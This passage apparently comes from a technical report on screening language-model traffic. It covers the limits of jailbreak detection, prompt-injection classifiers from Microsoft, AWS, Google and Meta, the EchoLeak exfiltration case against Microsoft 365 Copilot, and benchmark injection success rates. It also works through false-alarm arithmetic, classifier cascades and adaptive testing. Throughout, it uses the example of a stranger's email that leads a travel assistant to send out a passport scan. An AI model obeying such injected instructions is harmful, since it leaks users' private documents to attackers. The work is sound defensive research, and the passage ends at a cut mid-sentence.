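Glukhov and colleagues note that this strict result does not cover a screen that reads prompts and answers together, as an exchange classifier does. Such a classifier may have read the instructions for the code, but it still can't predict what every program in a prompt will do, or recognise a task that an attacker has split across separate conversations.

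### What the proofs leave possible

Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the screen has much less computing power than the model and cannot read the model's internals. A provider can relax both conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method, the model acts as its own judge, so the judge is as capable of understanding the request, although a jailbreak may already have misled it.

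A probe reads the model's activations, where some trace of a hidden request may appear if the model decodes it. The trace may not appear until the model is partway through its answer, so the probe has to keep running while the model writes. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees detection this way.

Training the model to refuse also helps, since a model that has decoded a forbidden request can still decline it. Even combined, these measures are unlikely to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance. When a new disguise succeeds, the provider can train a classifier to block it, as Anthropic did after Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5, but someone first has to find the technique and report it.

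## Catching prompt injections

In the email to the travel assistant, the stranger asks for something the customer could properly request herself, so there is no harmful aim for a classifier to detect.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier for harmful content, could identify prompt injections in texts from two public benchmarks. It raised few false alarms but missed about 72% of the attacks, even though its instructions described what to look for.

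### What an injection classifier has to know

A content classifier computes its score from the text alone. An injection classifier needs two more inputs:

$$f(\text{text}) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad g(\text{text}, \text{source}, \text{task})$$

The source is how the text reached the application, for example from the customer's keyboard or her mailbox. The task is what the customer asked for, within what the operator allows.

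Suppose that an assistant receives 1,000 messages a month containing an identically worded instruction to send a passport scan to an outside address. Customers typed 990 of them, mostly to apply for visas, and 10 arrived in strangers' emails. Because $f$ gives identical texts the same score, it must either flag all 1,000 and obstruct 990 customers, or flag none and miss all 10 attacks. The function $g$ can separate the customers' requests from the attacks.

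| Who asks for the passport scan | Customer's task | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Apply for a visa | Low | Low |
| A stranger's email | Find the check-in time | Low | High |
| An email that appears to come from the hotel | Complete the hotel's registration | Low | Uncertain |

Hotel registration is a hard case because some hotels ask guests for a copy of their passport. A customer who tells the assistant to complete the registration has more or less asked it to do what the email says. The assistant can't tell from the source or the task whether the email is genuine, so it should probably ask the customer before sending anything.

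The server can supply the source fairly reliably because it fetched the email itself. But if the customer pastes the email into the chat, the stranger's words appear to be hers. The task is harder to supply because people are often vague about what they want. A customer who asks about check-in times has authorised very little, but if she tells the assistant to deal with her inbox, she has authorised almost anything, and few instructions in an email would look out of place.

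PromptSleuth, the detector that compares tasks, relies on the fact that an injection must introduce a task nobody authorised, however the attacker words it. Wang and colleagues tested it on prompts that mix legitimate and injected tasks, which are harder to screen than prompts containing only one. PromptSleuth missed far fewer attacks than earlier defences but raised somewhat more false alarms than the best of them. The method should work well on the check-in question, where sending documents is plainly a separate task, but the hotel registration offers much less evidence of a separate task.

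### How current products handle the source

Microsoft's Foundry service for building AI applications includes two Prompt Shields, one for what users type and one for third-party content such as documents, emails and web pages. The document shield can run on tool responses, so it can check the stranger's email when the assistant fetches it. Both shields check for role-play, encoded text, invented conversation turns and attempts to change the system's rules. The document shield also checks for commands that would be suspicious in a document, such as those to access data, commit fraud or spread malware.

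A request for data can therefore pass when a user types it but raise an alarm when it appears in an email. But Microsoft doesn't describe comparing the request with the user's task, so the hotel's genuine request might look much like the stranger's. For operators with too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning, but that exemption would also cover emails from a criminal who breaks into a trusted hotel's account.

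Microsoft also offers a preview feature called spotlighting, which marks documents for the model instead of screening them. It converts them to base-64, an encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than instructions. The feature is off by default. It makes documents longer, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding even when the user hasn't asked about it.

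Developers using Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running models from several companies, put tags around the user's text so that the filter for prompt attacks checks only that text. This stops the filter from flagging the operator's own instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a system prompt, which gives the model a role and tells it how to behave, closely resembles an attack that gives it a different role.

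They do not identify third-party text, however. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the guardrails ignore everything outside the tags, so developers can leave out knowledge bases and other content they consider safe. If the travel company tags only the customer's question, the guardrails do not check the email. It can tag the email as well, but the filter then cannot tell the stranger's text from the customer's. A developer who calls a model through Bedrock's InvokeModel interface and forgets the tags gets no filtering of prompt attacks. The other guardrails then check the whole prompt, and a test with ordinary questions would not reveal the mistake.

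AWS's *Concepts* describes another Bedrock interface, which labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. None of these labels fits an email from a stranger. But the interface only returns scores, and developers can change the checks from one call to the next. The travel company's own code could therefore keep track of which texts are emails, submit them separately, and act on lower scores for them than for customers' messages.

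Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a single filter for injections and jailbreaks, which can screen PDFs, spreadsheets and other documents as well as prompts. Model Armor screens each prompt or response without the rest of the conversation, so it cannot compare an email with the question that led the assistant to fetch it. It also doesn't decode base64, so an operator combining it with something like spotlighting would have to screen the documents before encoding them.

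### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that anyone can download, originally had a way to take into account where text came from. The 2024 version, described in *Prompt Guard 86M*, sorted text into "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". The injection label covered any command that seemed out of place, such as an instruction on a website to recommend a product. The jailbreak label covered explicit attempts to override the model's instructions or training.

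Meta advised developers to check third-party content for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give commands. In one of Meta's examples, a tool's response directed the user to an unfamiliar website to reset a password. Its combined score for the two attack labels was about 0.97, compared with about 0.02 for a plain notice that the user had logged in.

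The next version dropped the injection label because, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the aim of detecting text that might cause unintended instruction-following had proved "too broad to be useful". The classifier now labels text as malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and otherwise as benign. The new version detected 97.5% of the jailbreaks in Meta's private English test at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 21.2% for the previous version. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective, which penalises the classifier for being overconfident about harmless prompts.

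That test measured jailbreaks. A polite email that asks for documents does not try to override anything, so it is benign under the new definition. This probably explains why Datta and Rajasekar found that Prompt Guard 2 missed all but one of the indirect injections in their sample. Meta's own results were much better, perhaps because they came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions that may be more obvious. There, the classifier prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%.

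| | Does the screen use the source? | Does it use the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | Yes, with separate shields for users and documents | Microsoft describes no such comparison |
| Bedrock tags | They mark what to check, with no label for third parties | No |
| Model Armor | It screens documents, but with the same filter as prompts | No |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | The developer applies stricter labels to third-party text | No |
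| Prompt Guard 2 | No | No |

An operator that uses Prompt Guard 2 can still set a lower threshold for emails than for customers' messages. But this makes the classifier more sensitive to signs of an override, which a well-written injection may not contain.

### Why small classifiers react to trigger words

Engineers fine-tune small injection classifiers on labelled examples, as they do other text classifiers. They usually start from a pretrained language model with up to a few hundred million parameters and add a layer that outputs a score. Training is quick; Datta and Rajasekar trained one version of their best design in about 75 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

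A classifier trained to catch injections may learn a shortcut. If the word "ignore" appears mostly in the attacks in its training data, the classifier can reduce its errors by reacting to that word and disregarding the rest of the sentence. Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code. A popular open classifier from ProtectAI flagged the question as an injection, with nearly all its attention on the word "ignore".

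Li and Liu set out to measure this bias and remove it. They first looked for words that are common in attacks and rare elsewhere, using

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where $R_b(w)$ is the rank of the word $w$ by frequency in harmless texts, and $R_m(w)$ is its rank in attacks. The most common word has rank 1. A word that ranks 4,000th in harmless texts and 40th in attacks has a difference of 3,960, which makes it a likely trigger. After a language model and three people with security expertise had removed irrelevant words, 113 were left. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them. The researchers call this test set NotInject.

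| Share classified correctly | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, given instructions | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| Li and Liu's classifier | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 2024 Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but let through only three of the 339 harmless sentences. The comparison may be unfair because the model's injection label was meant for third-party content, where any command is suspicious, and many of the harmless sentences were things a user might type.

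Li and Liu called their own classifier InjecGuard at first and later renamed it PIGuard. They reduced its bias in four steps:

1. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections.
2. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts that combined the flagged tokens.
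4. They added these texts to the training data and trained the classifier again from scratch.

The classifier got 87.3% of the trigger-word sentences right when the researchers restarted its training, compared with 68.1% when they only continued training the existing version. They also found that adding attacks to the training data can strengthen the bias. Before the correction, they had added 435 examples in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, which raised detection from 70.2% to 76.0% but lowered accuracy on the trigger-word sentences from 75.2% to 64.3%.

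*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model, and the earlier version of the paper reported 30.8%. Both figures are relative gains. In the earlier version, the best open classifier averaged 63.8% accuracy over the three kinds of text and the new model averaged 83.5%, a difference of just under 20 percentage points. GPT-4o did slightly better than the new model but took about 500 times as long.

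The correction may also work less well on real prompts than on NotInject. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 corrective texts from the same instructions, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise harmless sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. After the correction, the classifier still flagged about 14% of other harmless texts, which is far too many for a screen that blocks prompts automatically.

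More realistic training data might reduce both kinds of error. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated attacks and harmless prompts tailored to a given application. A classifier trained on these prompts missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms in Kholkar and Ahuja's own tests.

### When the user attacks the system prompt

A screen can look for signs of a direct injection without seeing the system prompt, such as a demand to ignore earlier rules or a request to repeat hidden text. If the screen also receives the system prompt, it can judge whether a request fits the application.

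| Customer's message | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demands that the assistant forget its rules and become a chef | The wording is suspicious | The request is also outside the assistant's task |
| Politely asks for a birthday poem | Nothing to flag | It breaks a rule if the company allows only travel questions |
| Asks for a refund above the limit and adds that a manager has agreed | Nothing to flag | The amount exceeds the limit, and the manager's agreement is unverified |

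The refund request could cost the company the most, but its wording is the least suspicious. A screen that receives only the message might well flag the request for a chef and let the refund request through.

The system prompt itself looks like an attack, so a screen that is given it may flag it. AWS uses tags for this reason. The screen has to use the system prompt as background but judge only the customer's message.

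The operator doesn't need to block every mismatch. If a customer asks for a poem, the assistant can decline and offer to help with their trip. The operator can reserve blocking for attempts to obtain something valuable, and can make those attempts less rewarding by giving the assistant no more access than the customer has. If the assistant can open only the customer's own bookings, a customer who overrides all its instructions gets little that they couldn't get by logging in to the company's website.

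### What a stranger can guess

An attacker who writes an indirect injection doesn't see the customer's question but can guess much about it. Travellers ask about check-in times, addresses and cancellations, mostly shortly before they leave. An assistant that answers from a mailbox must be able to search and read mail, and many can also send it. Companies advertise these abilities, so the product's help pages may list most of its tools.

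A designer should therefore assume that the stranger knows the tools and the general task, but not the exact question or when the customer will ask it. This helps a screen that compares the assistant's actions with what the customer asked, because the stranger can make his email look like a routine part of travelling but can't easily make it fit every question that might lead the assistant to read it. Answering a question about check-in times doesn't require sending a passport scan, however reasonable the email sounds. The assistant's proposed action may therefore be better evidence of an injection than the email's wording.

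An attacker can need very little access to inject a prompt. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails, chats and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could send internal information to the attacker. The email got past the classifier that Microsoft used to catch injections.

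Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it on its own servers. It reported that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of what researchers could do, not that anyone stole data. The possible loss was large because Copilot could read so much data and there was a way to send it out. Other defences failed as well as the classifier.

### How often injections succeed now

The latest attack success rates for leading models are low, but they depend heavily on the test. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. In September 2026,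 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. In the system card for Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against a coding agent, and safeguards lowered this to 2.09%. VentureBeat points out that the card's results varied by an order of magnitude across four settings, and that the browser agent did much worse than the coding agent. An operator should look for the result from the setting most like its own application.

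Safeguards around the model vary widely in how much they help. Anthropic tested a browser agent against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Adding the company's older safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

Attacks still succeed far more often in harder tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It covers newer models than the system-card figures above.

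| | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successes. The margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra above the two Claude models. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, just as Anthropic has one in showing that its models are safe. Still, Claude Opus 5 scored 0%, 2.0% and 10.0% on three tests, which is a good reason not to quote any single score as its injection rate.

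Operators who choose a model for its resistance to jailbreaks may still get one that is vulnerable to prompt injection. Neither of FAR.AI's searches found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet a third of PromptArmor's injections against it succeeded. Training a model to refuse forbidden requests doesn't teach it to ignore permitted requests from someone it shouldn't obey.

### Limiting what the application may do

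According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Opus 5's result doesn't refute them. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the same model failed a tenth of PromptArmor's tests. A low success rate also doesn't guarantee safety, because a language model may follow an emailed instruction that differs from all the ones its developers tested.

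An operator can accept this and still protect its customers by limiting the damage a successful injection can do. Willison argued in 2025 that the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The travel assistant has all three. Its operator could remove or restrict at least one:

- The assistant answers questions about bookings without access to the tool that sends mail.
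- It sends documents only to addresses that the customer has entered herself.
- Before sending anything, ordinary code shows her the file and the destination and asks her to confirm.
- A separate model reads the emails and may return only fixed items, such as a check-in time. The code rejects anything that isn't a valid time, so an instruction cannot pass through.

None of these measures requires the screen to recognise the stranger's email as an attack. Suppose he targets 10,000 customers and his injection works on 2% of them. Without limits, the assistant would send out 200 people's documents. If it had to ask each customer first, and one in 20 approved without reading the request, it would send out ten people's documents.

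That share would rise if the assistant asked too often, because people learn to click through routine questions. Confirmation therefore works best for rare and serious actions. The operator also has to account for every way data can leave the application. A link or image that loads automatically can carry data to an outside server even when the assistant has no email tool.

Restrictions make an assistant less useful. A customer who wants her passport scan sent to a visa agency has to enter or confirm the address, and a customer who wants her whole inbox handled overnight may not be able to have that. Operators will be tempted to loosen the limits as models improve. That may be reasonable for low-value actions, but injection attacks that succeed 2% of the time are still far too great a risk when the assistant can send passport scans.

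Permission limits also do little to stop false information. An injected email could make the assistant report the wrong check-in time or recommend a fraudulent payment page without using any tool. Screening still helps in these cases, as does showing the customer which email an answer came from. AWS likewise advises customers to clean inputs in their own code as well as using guardrails, because guardrails make a successful injection less likely but do not rule it out.

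## Thresholds, false alarms and the rarity of attacks

Most people who use a hosted model never attack it, so even an accurate screen can raise far more false alarms than true ones. This limits how a provider can sensibly respond to an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider receives 10 million prompts a day, and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Its screen flags 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless prompts.

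| | Prompts a day | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,999,000 | About 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are real. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 5,000 false alarms and raise the share to about 15%. The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the attack rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. With $d$ at 90%, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are:

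| Attack rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Catching more attacks improves precision much less than reducing false alarms does. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, a screen that caught 99% of attacks would add only 90 true alarms, and precision would rise to 9%.

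Test collections usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic, so precision measured on them is higher than it will be in use. On a test set that was half attacks, the screen in the example would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 8% on the provider's real traffic.

A detector's precision also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scored an attack higher than a harmless case about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

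A precision of 8% may be acceptable if the response is mild. In the example, blocking on every alarm would affect one harmless prompt in 1,000. Manually reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take about 900 hours a day, and closing an account after one alarm would penalize users for about 11 harmless prompts for every attack. A provider can therefore automate mild responses and reserve human review for very high scores or repeated alarms.

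The provider also has to estimate the attack rate, and counting alarms is a poor way to do it. If the true false positive rate were 0.105% instead of 0.1%, about 500 of the 900 supposed true alarms would be false. Reading a random sample of alarms would show how many are real, but not how many attacks the screen missed. The 100 missed attacks are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged prompts, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them, on average, to find one.

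### A threshold for each kind of attack

A provider should block a prompt when the expected harm from allowing it exceeds the expected harm from blocking it. If $p$ is the chance that the prompt is an attack, $M$ the cost of missing an attack and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless prompt, that means blocking when

$$pM > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a wrong block, the provider should block any prompt with at least a 5% chance of being an attack. If it does 999 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The harm from a miss, $M$, should include only harm that the model's own refusals and other safeguards would not prevent.

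The classifier's score usually differs from $p$, because engineers train classifiers on collections in which attacks are common. Suppose a certain score is 1,000 times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts. In a training set that is half attacks, a prompt with that score is almost certainly an attack. In traffic where 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a prompt with the same score has only about a 9% chance of being one.

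The costs differ between the three kinds of attack, and so do the best responses.

| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong block | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | Minor to catastrophic, depending on the subject | A customer, often a professional, gets no answer | Set a threshold for each subject, lowest for weapons |
| Jailbreak | The same as for the request it hides, and more if the method is universal | Novelists and programmers lose ordinary answers | Examine disguised prompts more closely, and block when the aim is forbidden |
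| Indirect prompt injection | A customer's documents or money, after a single success | She loses an email she needed | Withhold the email or pause the action, and ask her |
| Direct prompt injection | Usually the operator's loss, limited by what the tools can do | A customer can't use the application | Decline and continue the conversation |

Blocking a prompt stops a user who is attacking the model, at least until he rewords it, and the provider can count the block towards a ban. But if the user is the victim of an injected prompt, refusing her whole request helps the attacker. If the travel assistant stopped answering whenever it found a suspicious email, a stranger could disable it for any customer by sending one. The assistant should instead leave that email out, answer from the rest of the mailbox and tell the customer what it omitted. The provider should not count the alarm against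 her account.

A wrong block by a screen can also be worse than a wrong refusal by the model. Shire and Kim (2026), who test prompt injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that a user can sometimes rephrase or explain after the model refuses, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model.

Injection screens need a low false positive rate because one question can lead the assistant to read many texts. If the assistant reads 20 emails and the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 18% of such questions will trigger a false alarm. If the screen wrongly flags 0.1%, about 2% will. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors for agents, therefore reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged output as well as the rate per output.

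Engineers have to set the threshold again each time they retrain a classifier. Shire and Kim trained the same design five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages. They then tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

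### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade passes only the prompts that a cheap classifier flags to an expensive one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per prompt and escalates a share $e$ of prompts, and the second stage costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's cascade of two language models, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averages $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units, about 77% of it from the first stage. The final system uses a probe that needs almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so it averages about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eightfold saving, which matches the figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

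| For every 10 million exchanges | Two language-model stages | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated to the second stage | About 1,000,000 | About 550,000 |
| Refused | 3,600 | 5,000 |

For its two-model cascade, Anthropic set the second-stage classifier's threshold so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of ordinary chats. The full cascade refused 0.036% of Anthropic's own traffic, so the WildChat figure was the right order of magnitude but overestimated refusals.

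These figures are the shares of all traffic that were refused, including correct refusals, so they are not quite false positive rates. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at most 1,000 of the final system's 5,000 refusals could be correct. At least 4,000 would be false alarms, or about 0.04% of harmless traffic.

A cascade's detection rate can't exceed that of its first stage. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Even with a perfect second stage, it would catch only 95%. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a reasoning model to review whatever its probe-like guard had flagged. On a test of jailbreaks, precision rose from 95.2% to 98.3%, but the detection rate stayed at 95.2%.

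Google's cascade applies two thresholds to its probe's score. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe's score alone determines the classification when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the roughly 8% of prompts in between. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but false alarms that score above the upper threshold get no second check.

### How far refusals fell at Anthropic

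Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic in the 2025 paper. The final system, which the company ran in the background in December 2025, refused 0.05%. On 10 million prompts, that is a drop from 38,000 refusals to 5,000.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase over the model's own refusals, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Sharma and colleagues measured about 1.74%. The final system covers all four, so the improvement may be larger than the two figures suggest.

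The new design does not account for all of the fall in the refusal rate. When Anthropic rebuilt the old arrangement of separate input and output classifiers for comparison, the rebuilt system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Better training data or different thresholds may explain much of the fall.

The 0.38% figure also comes from a later version than the prototype that withstood the first bounty programme. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is far too much for a public service.

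An average refusal rate can hide groups of users who are refused far more often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them flagged the same share of WildChat. Biologists had the same problem with Claude Fable 5 at its launch.

### Combining three classifiers

Suppose the provider runs three classifiers, one for each kind of attack, and blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. Each has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If they rarely flag the same harmless prompts, the combined rate is about 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms a day on 10 million harmless prompts.

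The effect on missed attacks depends on how the classifiers' errors overlap. In this table, there are 1,000 attacks a day, and each classifier misses 10% of those it can recognise.

| | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier that recognises all three kinds | 100 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Three that each recognise only one kind | 100 | 30,000 | 3% |
| Three that recognise all kinds and err independently | 1 | 30,000 | 3% |
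| Three that recognise all kinds but share a blind spot | 50 | 30,000 | 3% |

If three classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. In the last row, 50 attacks are disguised so well that no classifier detects them, and the errors on the rest are independent. The provider then catches 50 more attacks than with one general classifier but gets 20,000 more false alarms, or 400 for each extra attack caught.

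For two classifiers that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10%, both miss 1% when $\rho$ is 0 and 5.5% when it is 0.5.

They also put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked the combined system. The strongest safeguard alone, a separate guard model, reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven together reduced it to about 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, 26 went unanswered with the guard model alone and 83 with all seven. Testing the safeguards one at a time would have predicted 60. Two of the seven change what the model receives, and the full combination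 led to 23 refusals that no safeguard had caused by itself.

Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar problem. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, precision would be 13% for the combination and 57% for the single detector.

A provider can reduce the combined false alarms by running each classifier only where its kind of attack can occur. For example, an injection classifier built for third-party content need not run on what customers type. The provider can also divide one overall false alarm limit among the classifiers, giving each about 0.033% in this example, but each will then miss more attacks. If the classifiers look for the same thing, the provider can average their scores and apply one threshold, as Anthropic does with its probe and second-stage classifier,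 so that their separate false alarms don't add up.

### Published rates on ordinary traffic

The share of harmless prompts that current guard models flag varies widely across datasets. Lin and colleagues tested several models on Alpaca (simple instructions), WildChat (a public collection of real chats) and OR-Bench (harmless prompts designed to look harmful).

| Share of prompts flagged | Alpaca | WildChat | OR-Bench |
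|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.62% | 5.47% | 8.64% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.39% | 9.95% | 4.50% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.24% | 10.32% | 0.30% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.43% | 13.02% | 7.71% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.55% | 14.98% | 8.72% |

YuFeng-XGuard has the best result on Alpaca, so an operator who chose by that column would pick it. At its Alpaca rate, it would raise 24,000 alarms in 10 million prompts, but on traffic like WildChat it would raise about a million. WildGuard has the worst result on Alpaca but the best on WildChat.

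The WildChat figures probably overstate the false positive rates, because a guard should flag some of these real chats. The researchers also counted anything the Qwen3Guard models called "controversial" as unsafe. These guards enforce broad policies, including rules on hate speech, so their rates are of little use for comparing them with Anthropic's classifiers, which look only for help with weapons.

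Exam questions and programming tasks are even less representative than Alpaca. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard blocked none of the harmless tasks from six such benchmarks, while a language model prompted to act as a judge blocked between 17% and 54%. These tasks can therefore expose a very bad screen, but blocking none of them doesn't show that a screen will raise few false alarms in conversation.

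Detectors can flag many more harmless prompts when those prompts are chosen to be difficult. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one text classifier blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than difficult harmless ones. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F₁ score above 0.98 wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold brought the false-alarm rate on those prompts below 10% for any of the three detectors they trained while keeping F₁ at 0.95 or more. They warn that these stress tests do not estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use, though a security company's traffic might resemble the test prompts.

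False-alarm rates can differ even for the same method on the same benchmark. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested GradSafe, a method that looks for signs of harm inside the protected model, on 1,805 harmless prompts, of which 1,000 came from OR-Bench. GradSafe rejected three of the 1,805, so it rejected at most 0.3% of the OR-Bench prompts. Lin and colleagues measured 5.93% for GradSafe on OR-Bench, perhaps because they used a different threshold or sample. *HE-Guardrail* attributes its low rate to a permissive rule that also let more attacks through.

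## Testing a screen against the attacker it assumes

Once an operator has described an attacker in a threat model, they need to test whether the screen stops that attacker. The quickest test is to run the screen on a collection of known attacks and count how many it flags. Because those attacks don't change in response to the screen, the test represents someone who copies a prompt, sends it once and gives up. It doesn't measure how well the screen works against an adaptive attacker, who looks at each refusal, changes the prompt and tries again.

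### What each kind of test supports

Suppose a screen flags 97% of a fixed set of 1,000 attacks. If the set is a fair sample of the prompts that people copy from forums, the screen probably catches about 97% of those prompts too. The result doesn't show how well it catches attacks that someone writes to evade it. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for testing agents, describes a fixed set as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution".

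A bad result on a fixed set of prompts is more conclusive than a good one. *Beyond AUROC* tests jailbreak detectors only on published prompts, on the reasoning that any gaps in coverage found there exist before anyone has adapted to the detector. Shire and Kim also state that their benchmark assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and never changes an input.

A single success in an adaptive test proves that there is a way past the screen, but a failure shows only that this attacker did not find one with the feedback and attempts allowed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends testing with both known attacks that the developers kept out of training, to check whether the defence generalises, and new adaptive attacks, to check whether it has merely moved the weakness elsewhere.

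The same results can also look very different depending on how testers count them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sets out two common formulas for the attack success rate (ASR):

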